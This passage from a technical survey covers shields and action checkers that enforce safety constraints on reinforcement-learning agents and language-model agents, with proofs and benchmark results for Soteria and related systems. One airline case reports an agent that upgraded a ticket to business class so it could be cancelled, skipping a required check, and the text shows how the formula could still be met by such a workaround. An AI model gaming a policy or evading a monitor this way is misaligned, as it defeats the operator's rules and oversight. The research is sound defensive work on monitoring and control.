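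A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield. During training, however, the shield complicates the link between actions and rewards. Suppose the agent chooses "open" at 95 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed. The agent can credit the resulting reward to "closed", since that is what happened, but it is less obvious what the agent should learn about "open".

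Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to assign a reward when the shield blocks the agent's proposal to open the valve. The agent can record a penalty for opening the valve, which teaches it to avoid the action without ever causing an overflow. Or it can give "open" the same reward as "closed", which gives it no reason to stop proposing to open the valve.

The post-shield has to stay on after training, whether the agent was penalized for unsafe proposals or got the same reward for them as for the safe actions that replaced them. Without penalties, the agent may routinely propose unsafe actions and rely on the shield to replace them. Penalties discourage such proposals but don't guarantee that the final policy is free of them.

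The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. This keeps the result closer to the agent's first choice, and the agent can update its estimates for several actions after a single step. If no action on the list is safe, the shield has to pick a safe one itself. Alshiekh and colleagues allow any fixed choice. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, choose the safe action numerically closest to the proposed one, but point out that this may not be best in the long run and that finding the best replacement is an open problem.

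Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs still converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this for agents that can see the shield's state as well as the environment's. For the tank, the agent must see how long the valve has been in its current position. An agent that saw only the water level couldn't tell why closing the valve at 50 litres sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. A post-shield must also choose replacement actions by a rule that doesn't change over time.

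### Why the shield is correct and interferes as little as possible

The proofs assume that the environment behaves like some MDP, that the environment model is conservative, and that the game starts inside the winning region. They do not require knowing the MDP's probabilities.

From any state in $W$, at least one action leads back into $W$ whatever the next observation is, and the shield permits only such actions. The agent therefore always has a permitted action, and the game stays in $W$. Since the error state lies outside $W$, the agent never breaks a constraint. This holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions, but it depends on the model. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game can reach the paradise state, after which the shield guarantees nothing.

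*Minimal interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. Suppose it blocks the valve from opening at 94 litres. To show that it has to, Alshiekh and colleagues imagine a second environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, and in which every change the model allows has a positive probability. There, the level might rise by 2 litres three times in a row and reach 100, and once the valve is open the agent can no longer rule this out. The agent cannot tell from its observations so far whether it is dealing with this tank or a safer one. Any shield that is safe for all environments matching the model must therefore block the opening.

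*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves a similar result for post-shields, whichever fixed winning strategy supplies the replacement actions.

However, the shield's interference is minimal only for the given model. If the inflow of the real tank never exceeded 1.5 litres a second, the valve could safely open at 94 litres, since the level would reach 98.5 at most. A shield built for 2 litres a second would still block this. Tighter bounds on the flow would give the agent more freedom but would be easier to get wrong.

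### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tried the method on five simulated tasks, using a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Task | What the shield had to prevent | Time to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | Hitting a wall, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | Hitting a wall or a moving opponent | 0.6 seconds |
| Car driving round a block | Hitting a wall | 2 seconds |
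| *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early without divers | Not given |
| Water tank | Overflowing, running dry or switching too early | Under 1 second |

The robots had to visit coloured regions in a set order. They learned with Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for each state and action. Agents without a shield broke the safety rules and collected penalties, while shielded agents did neither and tended to learn faster. On the larger grid, an agent with a post-shield found the best path only when it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for the rejected ones. Otherwise, it learned a worse path.

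Larger penalties for unsafe actions were no substitute for a shield. On the smaller grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties never reached the highest reward, although the ordinary unshielded agent did.

The car used a neural network that received its position and heading. The shield received only information about which sides had a wall closer than 60 pixels. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

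In *Seaquest*, the agent learned from images of the screen, while the shield got the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. The shield prevented all violations without affecting the agent's performance. This shows that a small shield can supervise a large network, but the shield never had to infer the state of the game from the images, and it would be much harder to guarantee that it did so correctly.

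For the tank, Q-learning and SARSA both found an optimal policy with or without a post-shield, but they found it considerably sooner with the shield.

The lack of violations is expected from the proofs if the simulators match their models, and the grid shields used exact models. The experiments are more informative about learning, as they suggest that a shield needn't slow an agent down and often helps, presumably because the agent wastes less time on disasters. Könighofer and colleagues found the same in a newer demonstration, in which a drone had to deliver packages while a second drone tried to hit it. Averaged over five runs, the unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward, but the shielded one got there in a fraction of the time and never crashed. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a shield can hinder learning, since visiting unsafe states sometimes helps an agent to generalise.

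### Constraints that change while the agent runs

An ordinary shield is computed for a fixed set of constraints, but a robot crossing unknown ground detects new obstacles as it moves. Corsi and colleagues designed *dynamic shields* for this situation. Their robot senses only a small square around itself. On their coarsest grid, the square has 400 cells, each either free or blocked, so preparing a shield for every arrangement would mean solving $2^{400}$ games. Solving a new game at every step is feasible but slow.

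One method prepares a separate shield for each cell, as if that cell were the only obstacle. When the robot's sensors detect several blocked cells, the program keeps only the actions that the shields for all those cells permit.

Combining shields can produce dead ends. For example, a robot that cannot turn round may come to a corridor that splits into two branches. If an obstacle blocks the left branch, the shield for that obstacle lets the robot enter the corridor because it can still go right. The shield for an obstacle in the right branch also lets it enter. But if both obstacles are there, the robot will have nowhere to go at the fork. The program therefore repeats the backward removal on the combined shield. This is faster than starting again because the individual shields have already eliminated many actions. Corsi and colleagues prove that the result permits exactly the same actions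 as a new shield computed from the same model.

The shield also treats everything outside the visible square as blocked, since there may be obstacles the robot can't see yet. The robot therefore always has a way to stay inside the area it has seen. After a move, the shield for the new view may leave no safe action. The robot then keeps using the previous shield, which is still valid as long as the obstacles don't move. The safety proof depends on this assumption, so it would not cover a street with pedestrians.

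Preparing the shields on a personal computer took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. In tests on 70 random navigation tasks, the average update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, which was up to five times faster than computing a new shield. However, the robot's model has a time step of 0.1 seconds, so if an update took several seconds, a real robot would have to stop and wait or move much more slowly. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck, because avoiding every obstacle doesn't guarantee that it reaches its goal.

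### Generating the model automatically

Writing the environment model takes expertise that many reinforcement-learning researchers don't have. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents two tools to make this easier. One of them, TempestPy, is a Python library that computes shields and connects them to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. The user supplies a model in the modelling language PRISM and a function that translates each observation into the model's variables.

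The other tool, MiniGridSafe, is a collection of small grid worlds with hazards such as slippery tiles and hostile agents. A single command generates the PRISM model from the grid world's definition. The user doesn't have to write a translation function, because the model and the grid world have the same variables.

In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. In the simulation, the adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but the generated model allowed it to move in the worst possible way, so the shield didn't depend on the route. Over five runs, shielded agents quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while unshielded agents kept getting caught and earned little reward.

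This approach works well in a grid world because a grid world is already a program with a short, complete definition. To model a warehouse or a hospital, someone has to decide what to include.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) generates a finite model by running simulations. The tool handles systems whose state changes continuously, such as a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion by hitting it. It divides the ball's possible positions and velocities into a grid and treats each cell as one state of the game. For each cell and action, it runs simulations from evenly spaced points in the cell and records which cells the ball is in when the player next has a choice. It then solves the safety game as usual.

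The guarantee depends on finding every possible transition. Brorholt and colleagues recall a theorem that if the finite model contains all of them, a shield for the model is also a shield for the continuous system. A model built from simulations may miss some and so fail to be conservative. For example, a bouncing ball loses a random amount of speed at each bounce, and an unusually weak bounce may never come up in the simulations. The shield then doesn't account for it. More simulations reduce the risk, and the user can test the finished shield statistically, but neither restores the absolute guarantee.

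Corsi and colleagues also divide a continuous space into cells, but they calculate a set of next cells that is certain to contain every possible outcome. This preserves the shield's guarantee, but the shield may block some safe actions. With a finer grid, it blocks fewer safe actions but takes longer to compute.

### How large a model can be

The backward removal takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. A model with ten variables, each with ten possible values, has 10 billion states.

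Könighofer and colleagues put the current limit at billions of states, citing work on probabilistic shields, and add that real applications may need far more. Everyday tools handle far fewer states. TempestPy lists every state individually, which Pranger and Könighofer say restricts it to small state spaces. Corsi and colleagues use binary decision diagrams to store large sets of states compactly, but even their finest grid has only tens of thousands of cells for three variables.

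The most effective way to keep a shield's model small is to leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. A drone's destination matters for its task but not for avoiding collisions, so the model can ignore it. But Brorholt and colleagues warn that leaving out the wrong variable can change how the model behaves and make the shield unsafe.

Another option is to divide the model into parts. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) does this for agents that see only part of the state. It computes shields for several submodels in parallel, with information passing between them.

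A finished shield can also take up a lot of memory if it stores the permitted actions for each cell separately. Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so Uppaal Coshy merges them into larger blocks and stores the result as a decision tree, which permits exactly the same actions as the original shield.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that robots often need shields that work directly with continuous states and actions. Such shields may be slow to run. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the overhead for five simulated agents steering round obstacles. The shield prevented all collisions but had an overhead of 31 to 40 times, even though it changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. They reduced the overhead by proving in advance that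 the agent's network acts safely in certain regions and switching the shield off there. But the proof applies only to that network, so anyone who retrains the agent has to repeat it.

The five agents were the best of more than 250, and none had a collision in 100 random trials. Formal verification still found situations in which each agent could hit a wall.

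## When checking one action at a time is enough

A shield takes more work to build than an action checker, but for some constraints both would block the same actions. Older results on security monitors help identify these constraints, and they also show that some requirements cannot be enforced by any program that can only block actions.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

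A monitor observes only one run, so the policy it enforces must judge each run on its own. A ban on leaking information doesn't meet this condition, because whether a value leaks depends on what the program would have done in other runs. The monitor also has no access to later steps. It has to stop a partial run that is unacceptable as it stands, even if later steps would correct the problem, because the program might end before taking them. Finally, the monitor has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

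One of Schneider's examples is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver. The seller may do nothing, and no unfinished trace proves that the service will never come.

Such a monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, because an eleven-second wait is visible in a finite trace. But the monitor can't enforce it by halting the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, halting would work.

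Schneider also notes that a monitor for a strict policy enforces every looser policy that the strict one implies, but it also stops some harmless runs, a trade-off that shields use.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, let monitors suppress and insert actions as well, so they can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, if an agent has to read back every file it writes, the monitor could do so itself before the session ends. It could also hold back the first half of a transaction until the second half arrives, then release both.

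Holding actions back is awkward with a learned agent because it usually needs the result of one call to choose the next. If the monitor holds back a booking, it has no confirmation to return. If it invents one, the agent continues as though the booking existed.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), returned to monitors that can only halt a program and divided events into two groups. A monitor can prevent *controllable* events and can merely watch *only-observable* ones, such as a clock tick, a hardware failure or an administrator's change to someone's permissions. They compare two policies:

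- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- A delivery must follow every request within three time units.

The login and delivery policies are both safety properties, but the monitor can enforce only the login policy. It detects the failure, counts the clock ticks and blocks any early login. With the delivery policy, the violation occurs on a clock tick, which the monitor can't block.

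Their general condition is exact. Let $U$ be the *trace universe*, the set of traces that can occur at all, $P$ the set of traces that the policy allows, and $O$ the set of only-observable events. Write $\sigma_{<i}$ for the first $i$ events of a trace $\sigma$. The policy has to satisfy

$$\text{for every }\sigma\in U\setminus P\text{ there is an }i:\quad \sigma_{<i}\text{ does not end in }O,\ \text{ and no continuation of }\sigma_{<i}\text{ lies in }P\cap U$$

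In words, every violating trace reaches a point where compliance is already impossible and the last event was not an only-observable one. The monitor can therefore step in at a controllable event. Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable if and only if it meets this condition, the empty trace complies, and an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace still has a compliant continuation.

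An engineer can apply the condition directly to a policy written as a deterministic automaton by looking for a safe state from which an only-observable event leads to the error state. In general the test is harder. It is PSPACE-complete for finite automata and for LTL formulas, EXPSPACE-complete for LTL formulas with time limits, and undecidable for automata with an unbounded stack.

The result is relative to $U$, which acts as an environment model with very few assumptions. In the example with logins and deliveries, its only assumption is that time never stops.

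### A refund deadline and a departing flight

Suppose the airline promises a refund within seven days of a cancellation. This promise has the same form as the delivery policy. If the airline hasn't issued the refund by the end of the seventh day, it has broken the promise. A checker that can only block calls can't prevent this, because no call causes the violation.

To address this, the airline can let the monitor issue the refund itself on the sixth day, which works if the payment service accepts the transfer that day. It can also tighten the rule so that the agent may cancel only through a tool that pays the refund in the same step. Then no refund is outstanding, but the agent can't cancel while the payment service is down, even if a refund two days later would have been in time. A weaker measure is to bar the agent from other work until it has paid the refund. This removes a reason for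 delay, but the customer still gets no money if the agent stops altogether.

The monitor also can't control when a flight departs, but this matters only for some rules. Suppose the agent may not cancel a reservation once the passenger has flown part of it. Only a cancellation after departure breaks this rule, and the checker can block it if it receives the departure update in time. But suppose the agent must complete every cancellation requested before departure by the time the flight leaves. If the flight leaves while a request is still pending, the rule is broken, and blocking the agent's calls can't prevent that.

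The same event is harmless under one rule and fatal under the other because the rules differ in whether the agent or the environment makes the last move in a violation.

### The tank at 95 litres

A shield protects the hot-water tank, although this test suggests protection is impossible because the water's movement is the last step in every overflow. The shield acts earlier, while the controller can still leave the valve closed.

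Take a checker that knows the flow rates but uses them to predict only one second ahead. It permits a valve setting if every level possible a second later keeps the constraints. The valve has been closed for a minute, the level is 95 litres, and the agent wants to open the valve. In the worst case, with 2 litres a second flowing in and nothing flowing out, the run goes as follows:

| Time | Level and valve | Is "open" permitted? | Is "closed" permitted? |
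|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 95 litres, closed for a minute | Yes, at most 97 litres follow | Yes |
| 1 second | 97 litres, open for 1 second | Yes, at most 99 litres follow | No, it breaks the three-second rule |
| 2 seconds | 99 litres, open for 2 seconds | No, 101 litres may follow | No, it breaks the three-second rule |

After two seconds, no action the controller can take rules out an overflow, though the outflow might still cancel the inflow. The checker applied its test correctly at every step, but only a different action at the first step could have prevented the problem.

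A checker with only the constraint model would still permit "open" at 99 litres and register the overflow only when it has happened.

In a dead end, every action available to the program breaks a constraint. Most people would close the valve early, because that wears it out only a little, while an overflow may flood a cellar. For the program to do the same, somebody has to rank the constraints in advance. The shield prevents this dead end by forbidding the program to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a limit calculated by Alshiekh and colleagues.

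A check that looked three seconds ahead would also have refused to open the valve at 95 litres, because it would have found levels of 97, 99 and 101. Three seconds are enough for this tank because the controller may then close the valve, and a closed valve never raises the level. Three seconds are also enough to guard against running dry. If the valve had to keep each setting for ten seconds, a three-second check would let it open at 85 litres, although the level could reach 105 before the valve was allowed to close. A fixed look-ahead therefore has to be at least as long as the longest time the agent can be committed to an action. Solving the game finds the necessary depth, so no one has to guess it.

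The shield's answer can also go back into the constraint model as ordinary rules. Counting in whole litres, these four are enough, together with the three-second rule:

- Open a closed valve only at 93 litres or less.
- Keep an open valve open only at 97 litres or less.
- Close an open valve only at 4 litres or more.
- Keep a closed valve closed only at 2 litres or more.

A simple checker that reads the level and the valve's timer can enforce these rules, and from any state in the winning region it permits the same actions as the shield. It doesn't need the flow rates while it runs, but the four numbers in the rules came from those rates and will be wrong if someone installs a bigger pump. Many hand-written safety limits probably also depend on an environment model that nobody wrote down.

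### When the two methods agree

The tank suggests that dead ends are the whole difference between a one-step check and a shield. This can be proved. Let a state $s$ include whatever the constraints need to remember, such as the valve's timer. Let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that the environment model allows after action $a$, and let $\mathit{Safe}$ be the states in which nothing has broken a constraint. The one-step check permits

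$$P(s)=\{\,a : \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq \mathit{Safe}\,\}$$

and the shield permits

$$\lambda(s)=\{\,a : \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W\,\}$$

where $W$ is the winning region. Every state in $W$ is safe, so $\lambda(s)\subseteq P(s)$. A shield never permits an action that a one-step check with the same model blocks.

Let $R$ be the set of states the agent can reach from the start by taking actions that the one-step check permits, and suppose the start lies in $W$. Then the two methods permit the same actions everywhere in $R$ if and only if $P(s)$ is non-empty for every $s$ in $R$, meaning that every state in $R$ has some action that keeps the constraints whatever the environment does.

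*If there is always such an action, the methods agree.* Every permitted action leads only to safe states, and these belong to $R$ by definition. Since each state in $R$ has a permitted action, the controller can stay in $R$ forever, so $R\subseteq W$. All outcomes of any action $a$ in $P(s)$ lie in $R$ and hence in $W$, so the shield permits $a$ too.

*If there is a dead end, the one-step check and the shield disagree somewhere.* Suppose $P(s)$ is empty for some $s$ in $R$. Then $s$ is not in $W$, because every state in $W$ has an action that keeps the constraints and leads back into $W$. The start is in $W$, so the agent must have reached $s$ from some state $s'$ by an action $a$ that the one-step check permitted. Since $s$ is a possible outcome of $a$ and lies outside $W$, the shield blocks $a$ in $s'$.

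The condition concerns one step at a time, but it has to hold in every reachable state. Checking every state could take as much work as computing the shield, but often it is enough to find one action that is always permitted. Under the flown-status rule, making no tool call is always permitted. An agent that waits hasn't cancelled anything, and no departure or change in the database can turn waiting into a violation. A shield for this rule would block the same calls as a checker, so there is no reason to build the shield.

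The theorem by Basin and colleagues is similar. Halting is their action of last resort, and their condition on only-observable events ensures that halting stays safe. A tank has no comparable action, because water flows out whether its valve is open or closed.

Office software can have dead ends too. Suppose an agent must refund every cancellation before it ends the session, and may send refunds only to the original card. It cancels a reservation, and then the payment service reports that the card has expired. The agent can now neither pay the refund nor end the session. A checker such as Agent-C, which checks only whether some continuation satisfies the rules, would have allowed the cancellation because the refund might have succeeded. An environment model that included rejected payments would have shown that the agent needed to check the card first.

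Rules can also block an agent's last resort, such as transferring a customer to a human. In the rules that He and colleagues wrote for the airline benchmark, the agent must check the flown status before doing this. If the status tool fails, the agent can do little except keep talking to the customer.

### How much of the environment each constraint needs

Constraints differ in how much someone has to know about the world to enforce them. The following ranking runs from the least to the most:

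| What the check uses | Example | What must be true of the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The call's arguments | An e-mail has a subject, and its address contains "@" | The tool uses the arguments that the checker saw |
| The call history | A flown-status check comes before a cancellation | The record is complete, and the earlier result still holds |
| The current state | The agent cancels an order only while it is "pending" | The reading is correct when the action takes effect |
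| The predicted next state | The tank will be below 100 litres in one second | The model covers every change possible in one second |
| All futures | The tank stays within its limits although the valve can't switch at once | The model covers every change along every permitted path |

He and colleagues list 98 formulas for customer service, file handling and similar office work. Going by their descriptions, nearly all fall into the first three rows. The clearest exceptions are obligations such as reading a file back after writing it. An action checker seems to cover most of the rules people now write for language-model agents. The list is somewhat selective, though, because He and colleagues set out to formalise rules that a program can enforce on a record of tool calls.

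The second row can cover more than simple orderings. *RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) has a language model turn the user's request into a plan in which every action has preconditions and postconditions. The checker keeps a list of the postconditions achieved so far and blocks an action if its precondition isn't on the list. It doesn't need a full model of the environment. On 144 simulated tasks, the share of runs with a failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the average quality of the completed work rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. The agent corrected itself after 68% of the blocked actions.

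A failure rate of 39% is still high. The checker can be no better than its specification, which the language model writes anew for every task. Batole and colleagues also add an action's postconditions to the list once the checker approves it. This is in effect a small environment model in which approved actions have their intended effects.

A monitor can also look ahead without an environment model. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, study anticipatory monitors, which consider every possible continuation of a trace. In one of their examples, a number must rise at every step and must equal 2 at some point. After the values 0 and 3, the number has risen as required but can't return to 2 without falling, so an anticipatory monitor reports a permanent violation at once. Most monitors check only the trace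 so far and would miss this.

As with Agent-C, the continuations include ones that the real environment never produces. The monitor would let the tank's valve open at 95 litres because some imaginable sequence of levels stays below 100. Reasoning about continuations also takes a lot of computation. The usual method translates the formula into an automaton in advance, which can take doubly exponential time. Winkler and colleagues instead rewrite the formula after each event into whatever remains to be satisfied. Their method solved 18% more test problems, although the automaton was about twice as fast on the problems both methods solved. For formulas with arithmetic, the problem is undecidable, so no method can always give an answer.

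Each further step of look-ahead with an environment model can only block more. Let $P_k(s)$ contain the actions after which the controller can keep the constraints for $k$ steps in all, counting the action itself, whatever the modelled environment does. Then

$$P_1(s)\supseteq P_2(s)\supseteq P_3(s)\supseteq\dots\supseteq\lambda(s)$$

In a finite model the sets stop shrinking after some number of steps and equal $\lambda(s)$ from then on. For the tank, this happens at $k=3$.

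A check that looks further ahead relies on more predictions, and their errors add up. If a new pump delivers 2.3 litres a second where the model assumes 2, a one-second forecast is wrong by up to 0.3 litres and a three-second forecast by up to 0.9. A check on a call's arguments avoids this kind of error because it makes no forecast. When a complete model isn't feasible, a compromise is to estimate how likely a violation is, as Pro2Guard does with data from earlier runs.

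### Soteria: verifying a plan as well as each call

Soteria, a system by He and colleagues, verifies an agent's plan and then checks each call. This adds look-ahead to a checker without computing a shield.

A language model first drafts formulas and tool contracts from the written policy, and people then review them clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When He and colleagues audited the results, they corrected some formulas and added others.

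When a request comes in, the agent writes its plan as a flowchart of tool calls with conditions on the branches. For standard procedures such as a cancellation or a refund, it can insert sub-plans that have already passed verification. The program verifier Dafny then tries to prove that every call meets its tool's precondition, that every path obeys the policy, and that the plan can't get stuck. The last of these is a search for dead ends. Let $\Sigma(s)$ describe everything that can be true when the plan reaches step $s$, and let $g_1,\dots,g_n$ be the conditions on the branches that leave it. The verifier has to prove

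$$\Sigma(s)\Rightarrow g_1\vee\dots\vee g_n$$

In the cancellation plan, one branch covers bookings up to 24 hours old and another covers older ones, so some branch always applies. If the conditions were "less than 24 hours" and "more than 24 hours", the proof would fail, because neither branch would cover a booking exactly 24 hours old.

If a proof fails, the agent gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times. After that, it uses the best partly verified plan. A verified plan can also cover obligations, such as reading a file back on every path that writes it and ends in success.

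During execution, the agent sees the remaining steps of the plan but may depart from them. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can follow the plan instead. A strict mode permits only the planned steps, so it would refuse even a harmless request to look up a second reservation. After each call, Soteria compares the result with the tool's postcondition and aborts if they don't match, because the proofs depend on that match.

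The verifier uses the contracts as its environment model and considers every result they allow, but only along the paths of one plan. The game used to compute a shield is far larger because it covers every action in every state. The plan also cannot contain loops. In conversations, the agent has to write a new plan for each customer message.

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks, and 43 longer tasks with files and documents from the benchmark Toolathlon. Soteria broke none of the formulas with any model, so its conformance was 100%. Its success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completed without a violation, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best alternative for each combination of model and benchmark. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show both ends of the picture:

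| Benchmark | Completed, no checker | Completed without a violation, no checker | Completed without a violation, best alternative | Completed without a violation, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The alternatives were an agent with no checker, AgentSpec, a second language model that judged each call (NeMo Guardrails), and a contract checker called Agent Behavioral Contracts. None exceeded 93.0% conformance on any benchmark. He and colleagues did not include Agent-C in the comparison and mention it only as related work. This omission matters because Agent-C also enforces rules about the order of calls and also reached 100% conformance in its own tests. Those tests used different models and an earlier version of the benchmark, so we can't tell from the published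 figures whether a verified plan improves on Agent-C.

The monitor enforced the formulas that defined conformance, so the 100% figure is less informative than a test in which He and colleagues added Soteria's parts one after another on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, conformance was 74% with an unverified plan, 80% after adding verification and sub-plans, and 100% after adding the monitor. With Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 54%, 58% and 100%. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking each call.

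The plan seems to help mainly by showing the agent what to do. On retail tasks without a checker, Opus 4.6 often collected everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human. It made the change in only 57% of the tasks that required one, but with Soteria it did so in all of them.

Other results are less favourable to Soteria. On Toolathlon, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks without a checker, counting runs with violations, and 18.6% with Soteria. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and three planning retries instead of eight, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec's 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Planning also raised the cost of an airline task with GPT-5.4-mini from 3 cents without a checker to about 12 cents with Soteria, although Toolathlon tasks became cheaper because the agents wasted fewer steps.

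Look-ahead can't catch a workaround that the constraints allow, as one airline case shows. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The unguarded agent upgraded one of them to business class, which makes a ticket cancellable, and then cancelled both without checking whether the passenger had flown. The agent still got full marks on the benchmark. He et al. count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, and they point out that Soteria would have required the missing check. But their cancellation formula accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed to be in business class. An agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and checked the flown status would apparently pass. A shield computed from the same formulas would permit this too, because it looks ahead only for violations of those formulas.

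### Checkers and shields side by side

| | Action checker | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| What people must supply | Constraints and access to the trace | Constraints, an environment model and an observation map |
| What it blocks | Actions that break a constraint now | Also actions after which the environment could force a violation |
| Dead ends | Can occur unless some action is always permitted | Cannot occur while the environment stays within the model |
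| Violations that the environment completes | It may detect them but can't prevent them | It prevents them if an earlier action could have, according to the model |
| Guarantee | The recorded trace satisfies the constraints | The constraints hold forever, if the model is conservative and the start is in the winning region |
| What can undermine it | Missing rules, and records that are incomplete or out of date | The same, and also wrong predictions |
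| Work in advance | Translating the policy into rules | Also building the model and solving the game, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables |
| Work at each step | From milliseconds to a few seconds, depending on the rule language | Usually a table lookup |
| Best suited to | Agents that can wait or refuse, such as an airline's service agent | Machines in surroundings that keep changing, such as a tank, a car or a drone |

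## What an environment model must get right for safety to carry over

The proof that a shield prevents every violation is about the environment model. It applies to a real tank only if the model matches the tank in certain respects. The model may allow many things that never happen in the tank, so it doesn't have to be accurate in the everyday sense.

### The observation map and the conservative abstraction

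A real tank has infinitely many states because its level varies continuously, but the model has about 600. The *observation map* $f$ takes each real state $s$ to the model state $f(s)$ that the shield looks up. Suppose the tank's sensor rounds the level up to a whole litre, and the map adds the valve's position and how long it has been in that position. If the tank holds 93.2 litres and the valve has been closed for a minute, the model state is "94 litres, closed for three seconds or more".

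Write $s\xrightarrow{a}s'$ if the real environment can go from $s$ to $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$. As before, $\mathrm{Post}(m,a)$ is the set of states that the model allows after action $a$ in model state $m$. The model is a *conservative abstraction* if

$$s\xrightarrow{a}s'\quad\text{implies}\quad f(s')\in\mathrm{Post}(f(s),a)$$

The condition requires every step between two real states to have a counterpart in the model between the states they map to. It doesn't involve probabilities, and Alshiekh and colleagues note that a finite model can satisfy it even if the real environment has infinitely many states or isn't known exactly.

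Alshiekh and colleagues state the condition for whole traces, requiring that no trace of the real environment take the environment automaton into its error state. This version suits models that must store information the current label doesn't show. The two versions are nearly equivalent if we count the automaton's memory as part of the state.

The definition covers the model and the observation map together, so a correct flow rate isn't enough to make the model conservative. Suppose an engineer knows that a pump never delivers more than 1.5 litres a second, and concludes that the reading, which is rounded up to a whole litre, rises by at most 1 each second. A tank at 50.6 litres reads 51. A second later it may hold 52.1 litres and read 53, a rise of 2 that the model doesn't allow.

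### From the model to the real tank

Let $W$ again be the winning region, $\mathit{Safe}$ the set of model states that break no constraint, and $\lambda(m)=\{a:\mathrm{Post}(m,a)\subseteq W\}$ the set of actions that the shield permits. The transfer proof needs four premises:

- *Start*: when the shield begins work in the real state $s_0$, $f(s_0)$ lies in $W$.
- *Transitions*: the model is a conservative abstraction of the real environment.
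- *Labels*: if $f(s)$ lies in $\mathit{Safe}$, the real state $s$ keeps the constraints.
- *Execution*: the action $a_t$ that takes effect at step $t$ is one that the shield has checked and permitted, so $a_t\in\lambda(f(s_t))$.

The claim is that $f(s_t)$ lies in $W$ at every step $t$. The proof is by induction on the length of the trace.

*The first state.* $f(s_0)$ lies in $W$ by the start premise.

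*From one step to the next.* Suppose $f(s_t)$ lies in $W$. Every state in $W$ has at least one permitted action. By the execution premise, the action $a_t$ that takes effect is permitted, so $\mathrm{Post}(f(s_t),a_t)\subseteq W$. By the transition premise, $f(s_{t+1})$ belongs to $\mathrm{Post}(f(s_t),a_t)$, so it lies in $W$ too.

Every state in $W$ lies in $\mathit{Safe}$, so the labels premise implies that each real state $s_t$ satisfies the constraints. Therefore, no real trace contains a violation.

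The proof uses the transition premise only for permitted actions in states that map into $W$. The model can therefore be quite wrong about what happens in a flooded cellar, because the shield prevents the tank from flooding it.

Control engineers rely on the same argument. In *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017), the controller for the real system maps the current state to a model state and applies the model's controller there. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) proves a version of the argument for shields whose model is learned from observed runs. The result holds once the learned model is an abstraction of the real system, which requires enough data of the right kind.

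The condition is stricter than it looks, because the same action $a$ appears on both sides. *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024) discusses a looser condition, *alternating simulation*, that still lets engineers turn any controller for the model into one for the real system. But the resulting controller may need the exact real state to choose its real action. For example, a drone's model might have the action "move one cell north". The thrust this needs depends on where in the cell the drone is, so a shield that receives only the cell number can't calculate it.

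Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, define a relation that avoids this problem. They prove that the relation is both sufficient and necessary for the model's controller to work through a fixed observation map, whatever the specification. The relation also allows for measurement errors. If the sensor on a tank holding 93 litres may read 92, 93 or 94, one real state corresponds to several model states, and the condition has to hold for each of them.

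### How each premise can fail

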